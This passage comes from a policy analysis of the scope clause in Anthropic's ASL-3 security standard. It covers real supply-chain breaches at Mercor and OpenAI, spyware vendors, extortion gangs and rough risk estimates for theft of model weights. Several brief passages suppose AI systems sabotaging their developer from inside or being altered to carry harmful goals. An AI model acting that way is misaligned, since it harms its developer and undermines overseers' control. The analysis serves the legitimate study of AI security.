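One of the victims was Mercor, a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the breach. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected organisations, according to teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, but Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* reports that nobody had independently verified the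 claim or established how Lapsus$ obtained the files. Some researchers suspected a link between Lapsus$ and TeamPCP, which would fit Google's description of criminals who trade with one another.

Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor in response, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The concern was about training methods rather than weights, but the case shows that a developer's secrets can leak without a breach of the developer's own systems.

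The other two cases date from 11 May, when TeamPCP put malicious code into TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications. Hive Pro (2026) counted 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, one of which normally has about 12 million downloads a week. The wider campaign affected more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the French AI developer Mistral. Tampering with software that Mistral distributes is a much lesser breach than reaching the servers that hold its models.

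At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes the company as saying it saw unauthorised access, aimed at stealing credentials, to a limited part of its internal source code. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* adds that the attackers stole some credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that they reached user data, production systems or intellectual property. The company still had to replace the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine, and it told users to update them by 12 June.

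Security companies disagree about whether TeamPCP was looking for AI companies. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign that reached LiteLLM did not specifically target AI infrastructure, while Dream described LiteLLM as the target. Both could be partly right if the group wanted the valuable keys that LiteLLM handles but did not care which companies had installed it. TeamPCP probably did not pick out Mercor in advance, since thousands of organisations were affected. The group therefore looks opportunistic towards AI developers, although it kept attacking developers' tools for months.

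These cases are limited evidence about the theft of model weights. They involve one group's campaigns, much of the analysis comes from companies that sell security products, and no account describes an attempt to copy a model. However, they show that an attacker who probably was not targeting OpenAI could get onto its employees' devices and into some of its code.

### Finding a way in by chance and staying

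Stolen credentials can turn an opportunistic attack into a persistent one. A gang whose malware collects passwords from thousands of programmers' laptops might find a working login for an AI company's internal code. The gang had not targeted this company, and selling the login would be the quickest way to make money. But after looking up what the company makes, the gang might decide that its model is worth far more and try to steal it instead.

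The gang now reads internal documents and searches for passwords to more powerful accounts, much as Lapsus$ did. It tries to reach the weights but fails because a second employee has to approve the request. An opportunistic attacker would leave at this point. The gang instead phones the help desk, and when that fails, it starts looking for an employee who might take a bribe. It has changed from an opportunistic attacker to a persistent one without learning any new techniques.

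It is unclear whether ASL-2 covers this attack, because the gang was opportunistic when it got in but persistent by the time of the theft. If attackers are classified by how they got in, the company's security should probably have stopped the gang, but Anthropic made no promise about it if they are classified by their behaviour at the time of the theft. It is probably more useful to read ASL-2 as requiring security that stops the entry, or at least detects and removes the intruder before it realises what it has found. ASL-3 doesn't have this ambiguity, because it covers criminal groups whether or not they chose the company in advance.

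A company that cancels every exposed credential at once, early in an attack, may lose only some source code. Trivy's maintainers had a chance to shut TeamPCP out after the first intrusion, but the group still had working credentials and came back about three weeks later.

Staying also carries risks for the attacker. Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte and that the gang can copy only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, so the theft takes 100 days. If the defenders have a 3% chance of noticing on any given day, the chance that the gang finishes undetected is

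0.97^100 ≈ 5%.

If the daily chance of detection is only 0.5%, that figure rises to about 61%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the defenders have an independent chance of detection each day. A company whose monitoring cannot detect this kind of copying would still miss it after 100 days.

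## Non-state groups with state resources

The ASL-3 standard covered even persistent criminal gangs, but it excluded non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. The exclusion is in section 4.2 of the policy, in Anthropic's list of attackers in and out of scope. The policy does not define several of the exclusion's terms, so whether a given group is in scope often depends on how one reads them.

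### The wording of the clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, lists five kinds of outside group and Anthropic's own employees as in scope, though a footnote excludes some insiders. It also includes state hacking programmes if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques (i.e., not novel attack chains)".

The next sentence excludes two kinds of attackers. The first is state programmes that "specifically target" Anthropic, "e.g., through novel attack chains or insider compromise". The second is a few non-state groups, which Anthropic numbered at "~10", that have "state-level resourcing or backing" and can also develop new attack chains that "utilize" zero-days. Anthropic's stated reason for both exclusions was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm these attackers can do.

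A non-state group is therefore out of scope only if it has state-level resources or state-level backing and can also develop novel attack chains that use zero-days. A rich gang that relies on stolen passwords stays in scope because it lacks that ability. Two brilliant hackers with no money and no government behind them also stay in scope, however sophisticated their attacks are.

### State programmes in scope

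The rule for state programmes looks simple, but it combines two distinctions. One is whether the state is aiming at Anthropic in particular, and the other is whether its technique is new. Anthropic's "i.e." treats an untargeted technique as the same thing as one that is not novel, although a state can combine the two in any way:

| | Familiar techniques | Novel attack chain |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at many organisations | In scope | Unclear |
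| Aimed at Anthropic | Probably out of scope | Out of scope |

Suppose a state's hackers send one Anthropic engineer an ordinary fake login page. The technique is old, which suggests the attack is in scope, but the hackers are specifically targeting the company, which puts it out of scope. The second reading is probably right, because Anthropic lists novel attack chains and compromised insiders after "e.g.", as examples of targeting. The result is still odd, because a criminal who sends the same page to the same engineer is in scope and no easier to stop.

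In the opposite case, a state finds a zero-day in popular software and uses it against every organisation that runs the software. The exclusion does not seem to apply, because the attack is not specifically aimed at Anthropic, but the attack is also not one of the familiar techniques that Anthropic put in scope.

Anthropic also based scope on the operation for states, but on the group's capabilities for non-state groups. A government can therefore be in scope when it sends a mass phishing email and out of scope when it carries out a targeted attack, while an identical mass email from one of the ten excluded groups is out of scope. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and it makes little difference in practice because defences that stop the government's email will also stop the group's.

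### Resourcing and backing

The "or" between resourcing and backing means that a group needs only one of them. Resourcing is the money, skilled staff, equipment and other resources a group has, from any source. Backing is a relationship with a government, which might pay the group, give it tools, protect it from arrest or tell it what to attack.

A large criminal business could have state-level resources without any government's support, while a small group of patriotic hackers might have a government's protection but very little money. Both could pass the first test. Investigators would look at a group's spending, staff and tools to assess its resources, but to assess its backing they would have to establish who supports it.

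The phrase "state-level" is ambiguous because states' resources differ enormously. RAND's classes offer two possible thresholds. A standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution involves about 100 people and up to $10 million, which plenty of companies could afford. A top-priority operation involves about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, which would rule out almost every non-state group. Many small countries could not afford either. Anthropic did not say which kind of state it meant, and the number of excluded groups depends heavily on that choice.

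"Backing" is equally vague. A government that commissions a theft is clearly backing it, but many governments merely decline to arrest criminals who attack foreigners. If declining to arrest them counts as state-level backing, the first test excludes far more gangs than it would if backing required money or orders. Lawyers and investigators use tests for state direction that would narrow the term, but Anthropic did not refer to any of them.

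### Having a zero-day and developing an attack

The second test concerns what a group can develop, which is narrower than what it can use. There is a market for zero-days, so a group with money does not need to find its own. It could get a working attack in at least three ways:

- It finds the flaws itself, writes the code that exploits them and links the steps together.
- It buys one or more zero-days from a broker and builds the rest of the chain around them.
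- It buys a finished attack, with instructions, and uses it as delivered.

The first group passes the test and the third does not. The second is harder to place, but the wording of Anthropic's sentence suggests that it counts. The group has to develop the attack chain, but the chain only has to "utilize" zero-days. A gang that bought a flaw in a web browser and worked out for itself how to get from an engineer's laptop to the weights would have developed a novel chain.

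A gang that buys an attack can do as much damage on the first day as the people who wrote it. But once the software maker fixes the flaw, the gang has to buy another attack, while a group with its own researchers can look for a new flaw itself. Over a long campaign, the ability to develop attacks is therefore more useful than a single zero-day, and it is reasonable for Anthropic to have used that ability to identify the strongest groups. Under this criterion, ASL-3 also had to protect against rich attackers who buy zero-days that others develop.

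### The figure of about ten

Anthropic did not name any of the groups it excluded or give a source for the number. The number first appeared in Anthropic's October 2024 version and stayed the same in the March and May 2025 versions.

There are decent reasons not to publish names. A public list could expose Anthropic to legal or diplomatic trouble, and some names might be wrong because attribution is uncertain. But the company could have explained how it arrived at the number without naming anyone, for example by saying whether it started from government intelligence, security companies' reports or its own staff's estimate. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is closer to five or to fifty.

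It is also unclear whether "~10" is an estimate or a limit. If it is a rough estimate of how many groups meet the definition, an eleventh group that acquired the same abilities would also be out of scope. If it is a limit, Anthropic would have to reconsider the exclusion once the number grew much larger. The first reading fits the wording better, since "~10" appears in brackets as a description. However, the exclusion is easier to accept when it covers a handful of groups, and if it automatically covered more groups as attackers improved, the standard would gradually weaken without any change to its text.

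The lack of a list also matters after a theft. If a gang stole the weights using a zero-day that it had found itself, Anthropic could treat the theft as a failure of ASL-3 or conclude that the gang was one of the ten excluded groups. Unless the company had recorded beforehand which groups it meant, it would be deciding who was in scope after learning who had succeeded. In the 2024 version, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and said that it would aim to clarify them in the next update. A confidential list, written in advance and open to an auditor, would have avoided most of the problem.

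### Why "non-state attackers" is a poor summary

The summary's label "non-state attackers" and the phrase "non-state adversaries" in the table of thresholds are both wrong, because they exclude the untargeted state programmes that Anthropic promised to stop and include the state-resourced groups that it did not promise to stop.

These errors are not equally serious. Untargeted state hacking may account for many attempts, but they are no harder to stop than a criminal's, so a reader who did not know they were in scope would be only slightly misled. The excluded groups are few, but they include the most capable non-state attackers. Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic claimed protection against these groups, when it made no such claim.

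### Who uses zero-days

Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes a yearly count of zero-days, which gives some idea of who could pass the second test. It counts flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was publicly available, using its own research, its investigations of break-ins and reports from others that it considers reliable. In *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025), the group counted 75 such flaws for 2024 and linked 34 of them to a type of attacker:

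| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2024 |
|---|---|
| State espionage groups | 10 |
| North Korean state groups that both spy and steal money | 5 |
| Customers of commercial spyware vendors | 8 |
| Criminals seeking money | 5 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 |

Google counted 90 zero-days in the following year's review, and for the first time it attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

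Spyware vendors develop tools for breaking into phones and computers and sell them, mostly to governments, which makes it hard to divide attackers into state and non-state. States account for 23 of the 34 flaws if the flaws are classified by who used them, assuming that the vendors' customers were governments. States account for only 15 if the flaws are classified by who supplied the attack, and some of those 15 may have come from private brokers. Anthropic's second test concerns development, so the vendors matter more to the exclusion than their customers do.

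Google's counts do not show how many groups Anthropic should have excluded. Google counted flaws rather than groups, so one gang might be responsible for all five criminal cases. More than half of the flaws have not been linked to an attacker, and those that have may not be typical, because a gang that publicly threatens its victims is easier to identify than a spy who stays hidden. Google can also count only detected cases, and it has raised its totals for earlier years as new ones were found. Some attackers who used a zero-day may also be unable to build the rest of an attack chain.

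The counts show that spyware vendors and criminals use zero-days every year, so a zero-day is not a reliable sign that a state is behind an attack. If "organized cybercrime groups" means what it seems to, at least some of these attackers must be in scope.

### NSO Group, a spyware vendor

NSO Group is an Israeli company best known for Pegasus, a program that can read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. The company says it sells only to governments, and Israel's defence ministry has to approve its exports. In 2021, researchers at Google analysed one of NSO's attacks, which could take over an iPhone through a message without the owner touching anything. They concluded that it rivalled abilities that only a handful of states were once thought to have.

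NSO clearly passes the test of developing novel chains with zero-days. It probably also passes the other test, which requires either state-level resources or state-level backing. The quality of its work suggests state-level resources, at least for attacks on phones, and its government customers pay for that work. State-level backing is less certain, because a government can permit a product's export without ordering or subsidizing it. NSO is therefore a good candidate for one of the ten places.

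The same attack could nevertheless fall under three different parts of the clause, depending on who used it:

- If a government customer used Pegasus on an Anthropic engineer's phone to get at the weights, this would be a state programme specifically targeting the company, and out of scope.
- If the vendor tried to steal the weights for itself, it would be out of scope as a state-resourced group.
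- If a rival company got hold of the finished tool and used it, that would be corporate espionage by an attacker that had not developed anything, and in scope.

The engineer's phone would behave the same way each time, and the security team might never learn which of the three it was dealing with.

The third case is unlikely while vendors keep control of their tools, but they can lose it. In 2018, Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the company's software and trying to sell it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. An ordinary criminal who bought a tool like that would still be in scope for ASL-3, even though the standard otherwise included no commitment to stop such an attack.

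Spyware vendors are another reason to question Anthropic's figure of ten. Google said in 2024 that it was tracking about 40 of them, with varying levels of skill. If even a quarter could develop complete attack chains and had enough money to count as state-resourced, they would account for all ten, leaving no room for criminals, mercenary hackers or armed groups. Anthropic either applied a demanding standard for "state-level", did not have spyware vendors in mind, or set the number too low.

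### Cl0p, a criminal group with zero-days

Cl0p is a Russian-speaking gang that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. It has repeatedly exploited zero-days in file-transfer software, including products from Accellion, Fortra and Progress Software. In the best-known case, in 2023, it used a flaw in Progress's MOVEit software to take data from more than 2,000 organisations. The US State Department then offered up to $10 million for information linking the gang to a foreign government. No such link has been publicly established, although the gang may well benefit from a government that does not arrest its members.

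Cl0p looks strong on the second test. In the MOVEit case, it used a zero-day to copy files from many victims within days. It may have bought some of the flaws it exploited, but it built its own operations around them. Anthropic's wording requires only that an attack chain be novel and use zero-days, and does not mention difficulty. One could still argue that Cl0p has not shown it can develop a chain that would reach model weights. Most of its victims were organisations that happened to run the same product, and attacking them is easier than reaching one company's best-guarded files.

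It is less clear whether Cl0p meets the first test. Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion, estimated in 2023 that the MOVEit attacks would earn Cl0p between $75 million and $100 million, well above the $10 million that RAND gives for a standard operation by a leading state institution. But earnings are not a budget, and RAND's figure leaves out the infrastructure that such an institution already owns. A gang also can't legally order a telephone company to hand over an engineer's messages, and it lacks access to foreign networks built up over decades. On balance, Cl0p seems to lack a state's resources despite a year of state-level income.

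Anthropic also put organised cybercrime groups in scope without qualification. Treating a group as in scope makes more sense if it easily fits that category and fits the exclusion only on a broad reading. Otherwise the exclusion would remove the most dangerous criminals from a standard meant mainly to stop criminals. Anthropic was therefore claiming to be highly protected against at least some attackers with their own zero-days. This is a demanding claim, but RAND's experts also expected the best criminal attackers to be able to use zero-days.

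NSO and Cl0p are both private organisations that use zero-days for profit. Their treatment differs based on whether they have state-level resources or backing, the condition for which Anthropic gave the least guidance.

### The clause from 2023 to 2025

The original policy, version 1.0 from September 2023, made no exception for non-state groups with unusual resources. It said that at ASL-3 developers should "harden security against non-state attackers and provide some defense against state-level attackers".

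Anthropic added the lists of attackers in version 2.0, in October 2024, and said the change "clarified" who was in and out of scope. The new text was clearer, since "non-state attackers" could mean almost anyone, but it also narrowed the company's claim. The earlier general promise of some defence against states now covered only untargeted state programmes, and roughly ten non-state groups that the old wording seemed to cover fell out of scope.

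| Version | Date | Attackers that ASL-3 security should stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Non-state attackers, with some defence against states |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The listed groups, without targeted state programmes and about ten state-resourced groups |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same, with more insiders excluded |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No list for ASL-3; attackers vary with what a model can do |

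The clause did not change between October 2024 and February 2026. In version 2.1, Anthropic split its thresholds and added one for models that could help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. In version 2.2, it changed only the footnote on insiders.

Anthropic presumably meant to cover state-resourced groups at the next level, ASL-4. It described the ASL-4 Security Standard as protection against "state-level adversaries", a phrase broad enough to include non-state groups with a state's abilities. In version 2.2, Anthropic still had not set out what ASL-4 involved and promised more information in a future update, but the next update replaced the whole structure.

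### What replaced it in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain the exclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's main justification for the rewrite as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slowed down on its own might only hand the lead to less careful competitors. Anthropic had prepared for a version of this problem in a footnote to its 2024 policy, where it said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

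Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for the protections it has in place. It has undertaken to keep them at least as strong, but no longer attaches a list of attackers to them. Instead, it recommends what every leading developer should be able to show once a model reaches a given ability. In version 3.4, from July 2026, three of the thresholds concern people who might use or steal the model:

| What the model can do | Attackers the developer should address | Security suggested |
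|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to make new kinds of weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the most access | Roughly RAND's SL4, with strong internal controls |

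A fourth threshold concerns AI systems that might themselves carry out sabotage, a kind of attacker that the old clause did not include. Anthropic now counts AI systems among the insiders it plans to monitor, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the security of model weights among the measures for blocking misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models.

The first threshold keeps something close to the old exclusion. A group with a state's resources is neither an individual nor a small team, so a developer would not have to show that the model adds little to what such a group can do. The recommendation is also less demanding than ASL-3 was, since it mentions precautions against opportunistic theft, while ASL-3 covered persistent criminals. Anthropic nevertheless plans to keep or improve its own ASL-3 protections.

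However, the new wording describes who might cause harm with the model, not necessarily who steals it. A developer has to argue that small teams will not become significantly more dangerous "via theft of model weights". If a spyware vendor stole the weights and published them, small teams could use them, and the developer's argument would fail. The old clause would have excluded this theft because of the vendor's abilities.

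The exclusion disappears at the two higher thresholds. "Well-resourced" attackers and teams "backed by top-tier states" cannot reasonably be read as leaving out the ten groups. The bar for being well-resourced is also fairly low. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave the example of moderately resourced teams with expert support. The current text, revised in May 2026, describes a programme with millions of dollars and the help of recent PhDs from leading universities, which a successful criminal gang could afford.

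The suggested security level, SL4, does not quite match the attackers in the last row. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state institutions, but RAND reserved SL5 for their top-priority operations. A leading state might make a model that could automate AI research a top-priority target. If it did, SL4 would not be enough by RAND's definition, and it could also fail against a group that the state had given its best tools.

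Anthropic's own plans are less specific about attackers than these industry-wide recommendations. The plans include experimental research on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched these projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also describes a goal about finding jailbreaks, which the company has since marked as completed and which could help it stay ahead of state-sponsored groups. That goal concerns misuse of the product, not theft of the weights.

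For the higher thresholds, Anthropic has replaced the policy's old exception with a new one. It says the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system of safety rules, and that those who are bound need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A rival developer, and perhaps a government, could leave the list of attackers by joining such a system. A gang like Cl0p would be unlikely to join, or to be believed if it did, so some of the groups Anthropic excluded in 2024 for being too strong could be among the last attackers left in scope.

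## The argument for excluding state-resourced groups

Anthropic justified the exclusion with half a sentence about uplift and further testing. It did not spell out the argument behind that sentence, but the rest of the policy supplies most of the pieces:

1. A developer should match its security to the harm that a theft would add.
2. The weapons threshold for ASL-3 concerns help for people with basic technical training.
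3. Groups with a state's resources would gain little from help of that kind.
4. Further testing should confirm that they would gain little.
5. The developer may therefore leave those groups out of scope at this level.

Anthropic called this threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Keeping a model that can tutor an undergraduate away from that undergraduate might prevent a great deal of harm. A state weapons laboratory that already employs virologists would learn little from the same model, so denying the laboratory access prevents little harm.

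### Matching security to the harm a theft would add

Anthropic said that its safeguards should be proportional to a model's risks, with the strictest reserved for the most dangerous models. That principle is hard to dispute when applied to models, but the exclusion applies it to attackers, and the same defence can work against different kinds of attacker. A limit on how fast data can leave the company's servers, for example, slows down every thief, whoever they work for. Excluding the strongest groups therefore saves a developer only the cost of the extra defences needed against them.

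The harm a theft adds also depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. Anthropic deliberately kept 2023 as the baseline for CBRN-3 to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating, but a thief in 2026 has more alternatives. If a comparable model were free to download, stealing Claude would help any thief very little, even though Claude would still be over the CBRN-3 threshold. For a state-resourced group, the relevant comparison is with its own experts, and outsiders rarely know who they are. The threshold is therefore only a rough guide to the harm a particular theft would add.

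### Who gains at each threshold

Anthropic worried that a CBRN-3 model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass casualties, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, it noted that people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and that a capable model could raise novices to the level of experts. By then Anthropic had narrowed its analysis to chemical and biological weapons, because a shortage of materials holds back nuclear and radiological weapons more than a shortage of knowledge does.

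A state programme with its own biologists could already cause such harm, so giving it the model doesn't increase the number of actors who could. But this reasoning applies to a non-state group only if it, too, could already cause such harm.

At higher thresholds the claim that state-resourced groups gain little stops being true, and Anthropic asked for stronger security:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Would a state-resourced group gain little? | Security |
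|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Help people with basic technical training make weapons | Yes, if it already has weapons experts | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | No | ASL-4 (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Probably not, but Anthropic did not see theft as the main danger | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | No, if it has enough computing power | ASL-4 at least |

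For CBRN-4, Anthropic had in mind a model that could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A group that can afford to hire such biologists would gain a lot from that model, and so would many governments.

AI R&D-5 concerns the speed of AI research. Anthropic measured progress by "effective" training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, and estimated that it grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would reach the threshold if it led to two years of such progress in one, or 35 × 35 = 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic replaced this with two tests. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether the pace of progress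 doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling the pace would turn a 9-fold improvement in a year into an 81-fold one.

A thief with large data centres could use such a model to catch up with its developer or overtake it, while a gang without them would gain less. Anthropic warned that an authoritarian government with a growing lead in AI might use that lead to gain unexpected power to wage war and surveil its citizens, and thought the stakes could be several times those of any other threat it had analysed.

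The argument doesn't fit the AI R&D-4 threshold. That threshold called for ASL-3 security, which excluded the same groups, but Anthropic explained in 2025 that the dangers at this level come from AI systems that sabotage the company from inside and generally do not depend on theft. The exclusion then rests mainly on a claim about where the danger lies, rather than on what a thief would gain. Yet a well-funded group that wanted to build its own models could make good use of an unlimited supply of junior researchers.

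### Hackers without biologists

Anthropic identified the excluded non-state groups by their resources or backing and by their ability to build new attack chains. Neither criterion has much to do with making weapons. A spyware vendor like NSO needs people who understand phones, and an extortion gang like Cl0p needs people who understand corporate software, but their work doesn't require virologists.

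Such a group may even fit Anthropic's description of the people a CBRN-3 model would help most. A team of excellent programmers with $10 million, a year to work and no knowledge of biology meets every condition in the company's test.

One reply is that a model would add less for these groups than for a lone graduate, because a rich group can hire trained biologists and a government backer can lend its own. This argument works fairly well for known weapons, for which ordinary specialists may be enough, but less well for new ones. Anthropic now describes the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons as scarce human expertise, held by a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. A gang would struggle to recruit one of them whatever it paid, and the person it approached might go to the police, a risk it would not run by using a stolen model.

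Another reply is that these groups don't want to make such weapons. Spyware vendors and extortion gangs want money, and a pandemic would hurt their business. This is probably the best practical reason not to worry about what they would do with the model themselves. But Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion concerns their ability to do harm, and if a lack of motive were enough to exclude a group, it would also exclude most of the criminal gangs that ASL-3 covers.

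There is some evidence of what well-supported actors gain from a model, though it comes from misuse of the ordinary product. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each actor's activity. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the cases included weapons software and biological research, and that some had ties to China, Russia, Iran or Yemen. Speed and scale matter because a group that could already do something may do it faster or more often with help. The cases suggest that capable people find the model worth using, but they do not establish that it gave anyone a weapon they could not otherwise have made.

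On balance, the claim that state-resourced groups would gain little is convincing when applied to a government's weapons programme or a group that can call on one, but it is mostly an assumption for a hacking business with no such connection.

### When the thief passes the weights on

A group that steals a model's weights can cause harm without using the model itself. It might sell the weights, publish them if the developer refuses to pay a ransom, or lose them to a dishonest employee. The people with basic technical training, whom ASL-3 was meant to keep away from the model, would then have it.

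Suppose that there is a 5% chance that one of the excluded groups steals the weights, and a 20% chance that a group that has stolen them lets them reach low-skilled users. The chance of both is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

The thief's own gain does not appear anywhere in this calculation. It could be zero and the result would be the same.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they can be compared with the risk from criminal gangs, which are in scope. Suppose ASL-3 works well against the gangs and they have only a 2% chance of stealing the weights, but they would pass them on half the time because they make money by selling stolen files. The chance of a release through the gangs would also be 1%, so the groups Anthropic left out would account for half of the total risk. If the 5% applied separately to each of ten groups acting independently, the chance of at least one release would be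 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%.

Whether a 1% chance justifies more security depends on what a release would cost. In its Risk Report, Anthropic cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States. Suppose that better security would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, and so the chance of release from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose also that a release would carry a 1% chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19. The expected saving is

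0.008 × 0.01 × $16 trillion ≈ $1.3 billion.

That would pay for a lot of security, but nearly all the benefit would go to people other than the developer, which is one reason to doubt that a company would spend the money without outside pressure.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 20%. A group stealing for a government has good reason to keep the weights secret, because publishing them would give rivals the same advantage, so its figure might be 2%. For an extortion gang whose victim has refused to pay, the figure might be 60%, since the gang threatened to publish. Even careful groups can lose control of what they have, as the charges against the former NSO employee suggest. The size of the risk therefore depends on which ten groups Anthropic had in mind.

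Low-skilled people can also get an unguarded model in other ways, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft. A developer can also provide access by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. If routes like these account for most of the danger, stopping ten more groups of thieves would reduce the total danger only slightly. However, the company can repair a classifier or close a contractor's account, but it can do nothing about weights already on the internet.

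The possibility that a group would publish stolen weights weakens the argument more than any doubt about what hackers know. Even if the excluded groups would gain nothing from the model themselves, a theft by one of them could still add substantial harm. Anthropic itself described the CBRN-3 danger as large numbers of people having access to unguarded models, and publishing the weights is the most direct way to cause that.

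### A prediction about testing

Anthropic predicted that testing "should confirm" its view, and version 2.2 required it to check. After any move to ASL-3, Anthropic had to carry out a second assessment to show that the model was well short of the thresholds that required stronger protections. The testers had to assume that someone might jailbreak or steal the model, so they tested versions without the training that makes it refuse. They also had to allow for the tools and further training that a realistic attacker might use. In the first such assessment, in May 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, as it had predicted.

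But the check does not quite test the prediction. The question for ASL-4 was whether a model had reached CBRN-4, which depends on how much it helps teams of trained biologists. Evidence that those teams would learn little from a model is not evidence about skilled hackers who know no biology. CBRN-3 describes people like them, and a model under ASL-3 has either crossed that threshold or come too close for Anthropic to rule it out.

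Anthropic also assumed a weaker attacker in its tests than the excluded groups. When it judged how much someone might improve the model after the tests, it considered techniques available to a moderately resourced group and left out those that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state-resourced group might have both, and could get more out of the stolen weights than the tests had suggested.

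A smaller problem is that a model's weights exist before its test results do, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. Anthropic aimed to finish its tests within about a month, but anyone who stole the weights during that month would keep them regardless of the results.

Since then, the results have become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. The tests were also not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

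Tests of AI research ability had similar problems. On one of Anthropic's internal test suites, a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company still judged that the model did not match one, partly because none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It had already conceded that these judgements were "more subjective than we would like". METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was very low.

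By August 2026, Anthropic itself was expressing more doubt. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company kept its rating for new chemical and biological weapons at "low", but with substantial uncertainty. The true uplift for state-resourced groups may still be small, but an exclusion that depends on testing becomes harder to defend as the tests stop giving clear answers.

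### Harm that the weapons threshold does not measure

For a group of expert hackers, the most obvious use of a stolen model is hacking. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed advanced cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation but set no threshold for them. It thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, partly because defenders could use the same abilities. According to rud.is, the company still had no cyber threshold in August 2026, although concerns about hacking had driven more of the changes in its latest Risk Report than anything else. A model could therefore make one of the excluded groups much more dangerous at hacking without reaching any threshold in the policy.

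Theft can also do strategic and economic harm. A government that obtains a leading model may narrow a technological gap that its rivals were relying on. A company that buys the stolen weights can compete with the developer that paid for them. An intruder who can reach the weights might alter them rather than copy them. Anthropic warned that a successful attack could leave a model with harmful goals or undermine its other safety measures.

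In Anthropic's defence, it wrote the policy to deal with catastrophic risks and said plainly that other risks matter too. It also has strong commercial reasons to protect its models from rivals, with or without a safety policy. But it justified the exclusion by saying that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' "ability to do harm", and the CBRN thresholds could support that claim only for harm from weapons.

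### Whether a developer could stop them

Another argument for the exclusion is that no company can yet reliably stop attackers this strong, so none should promise to. Anthropic did not give this reason in the clause itself, but came closest to doing so in February 2026, when it explained why it had rewritten the policy.

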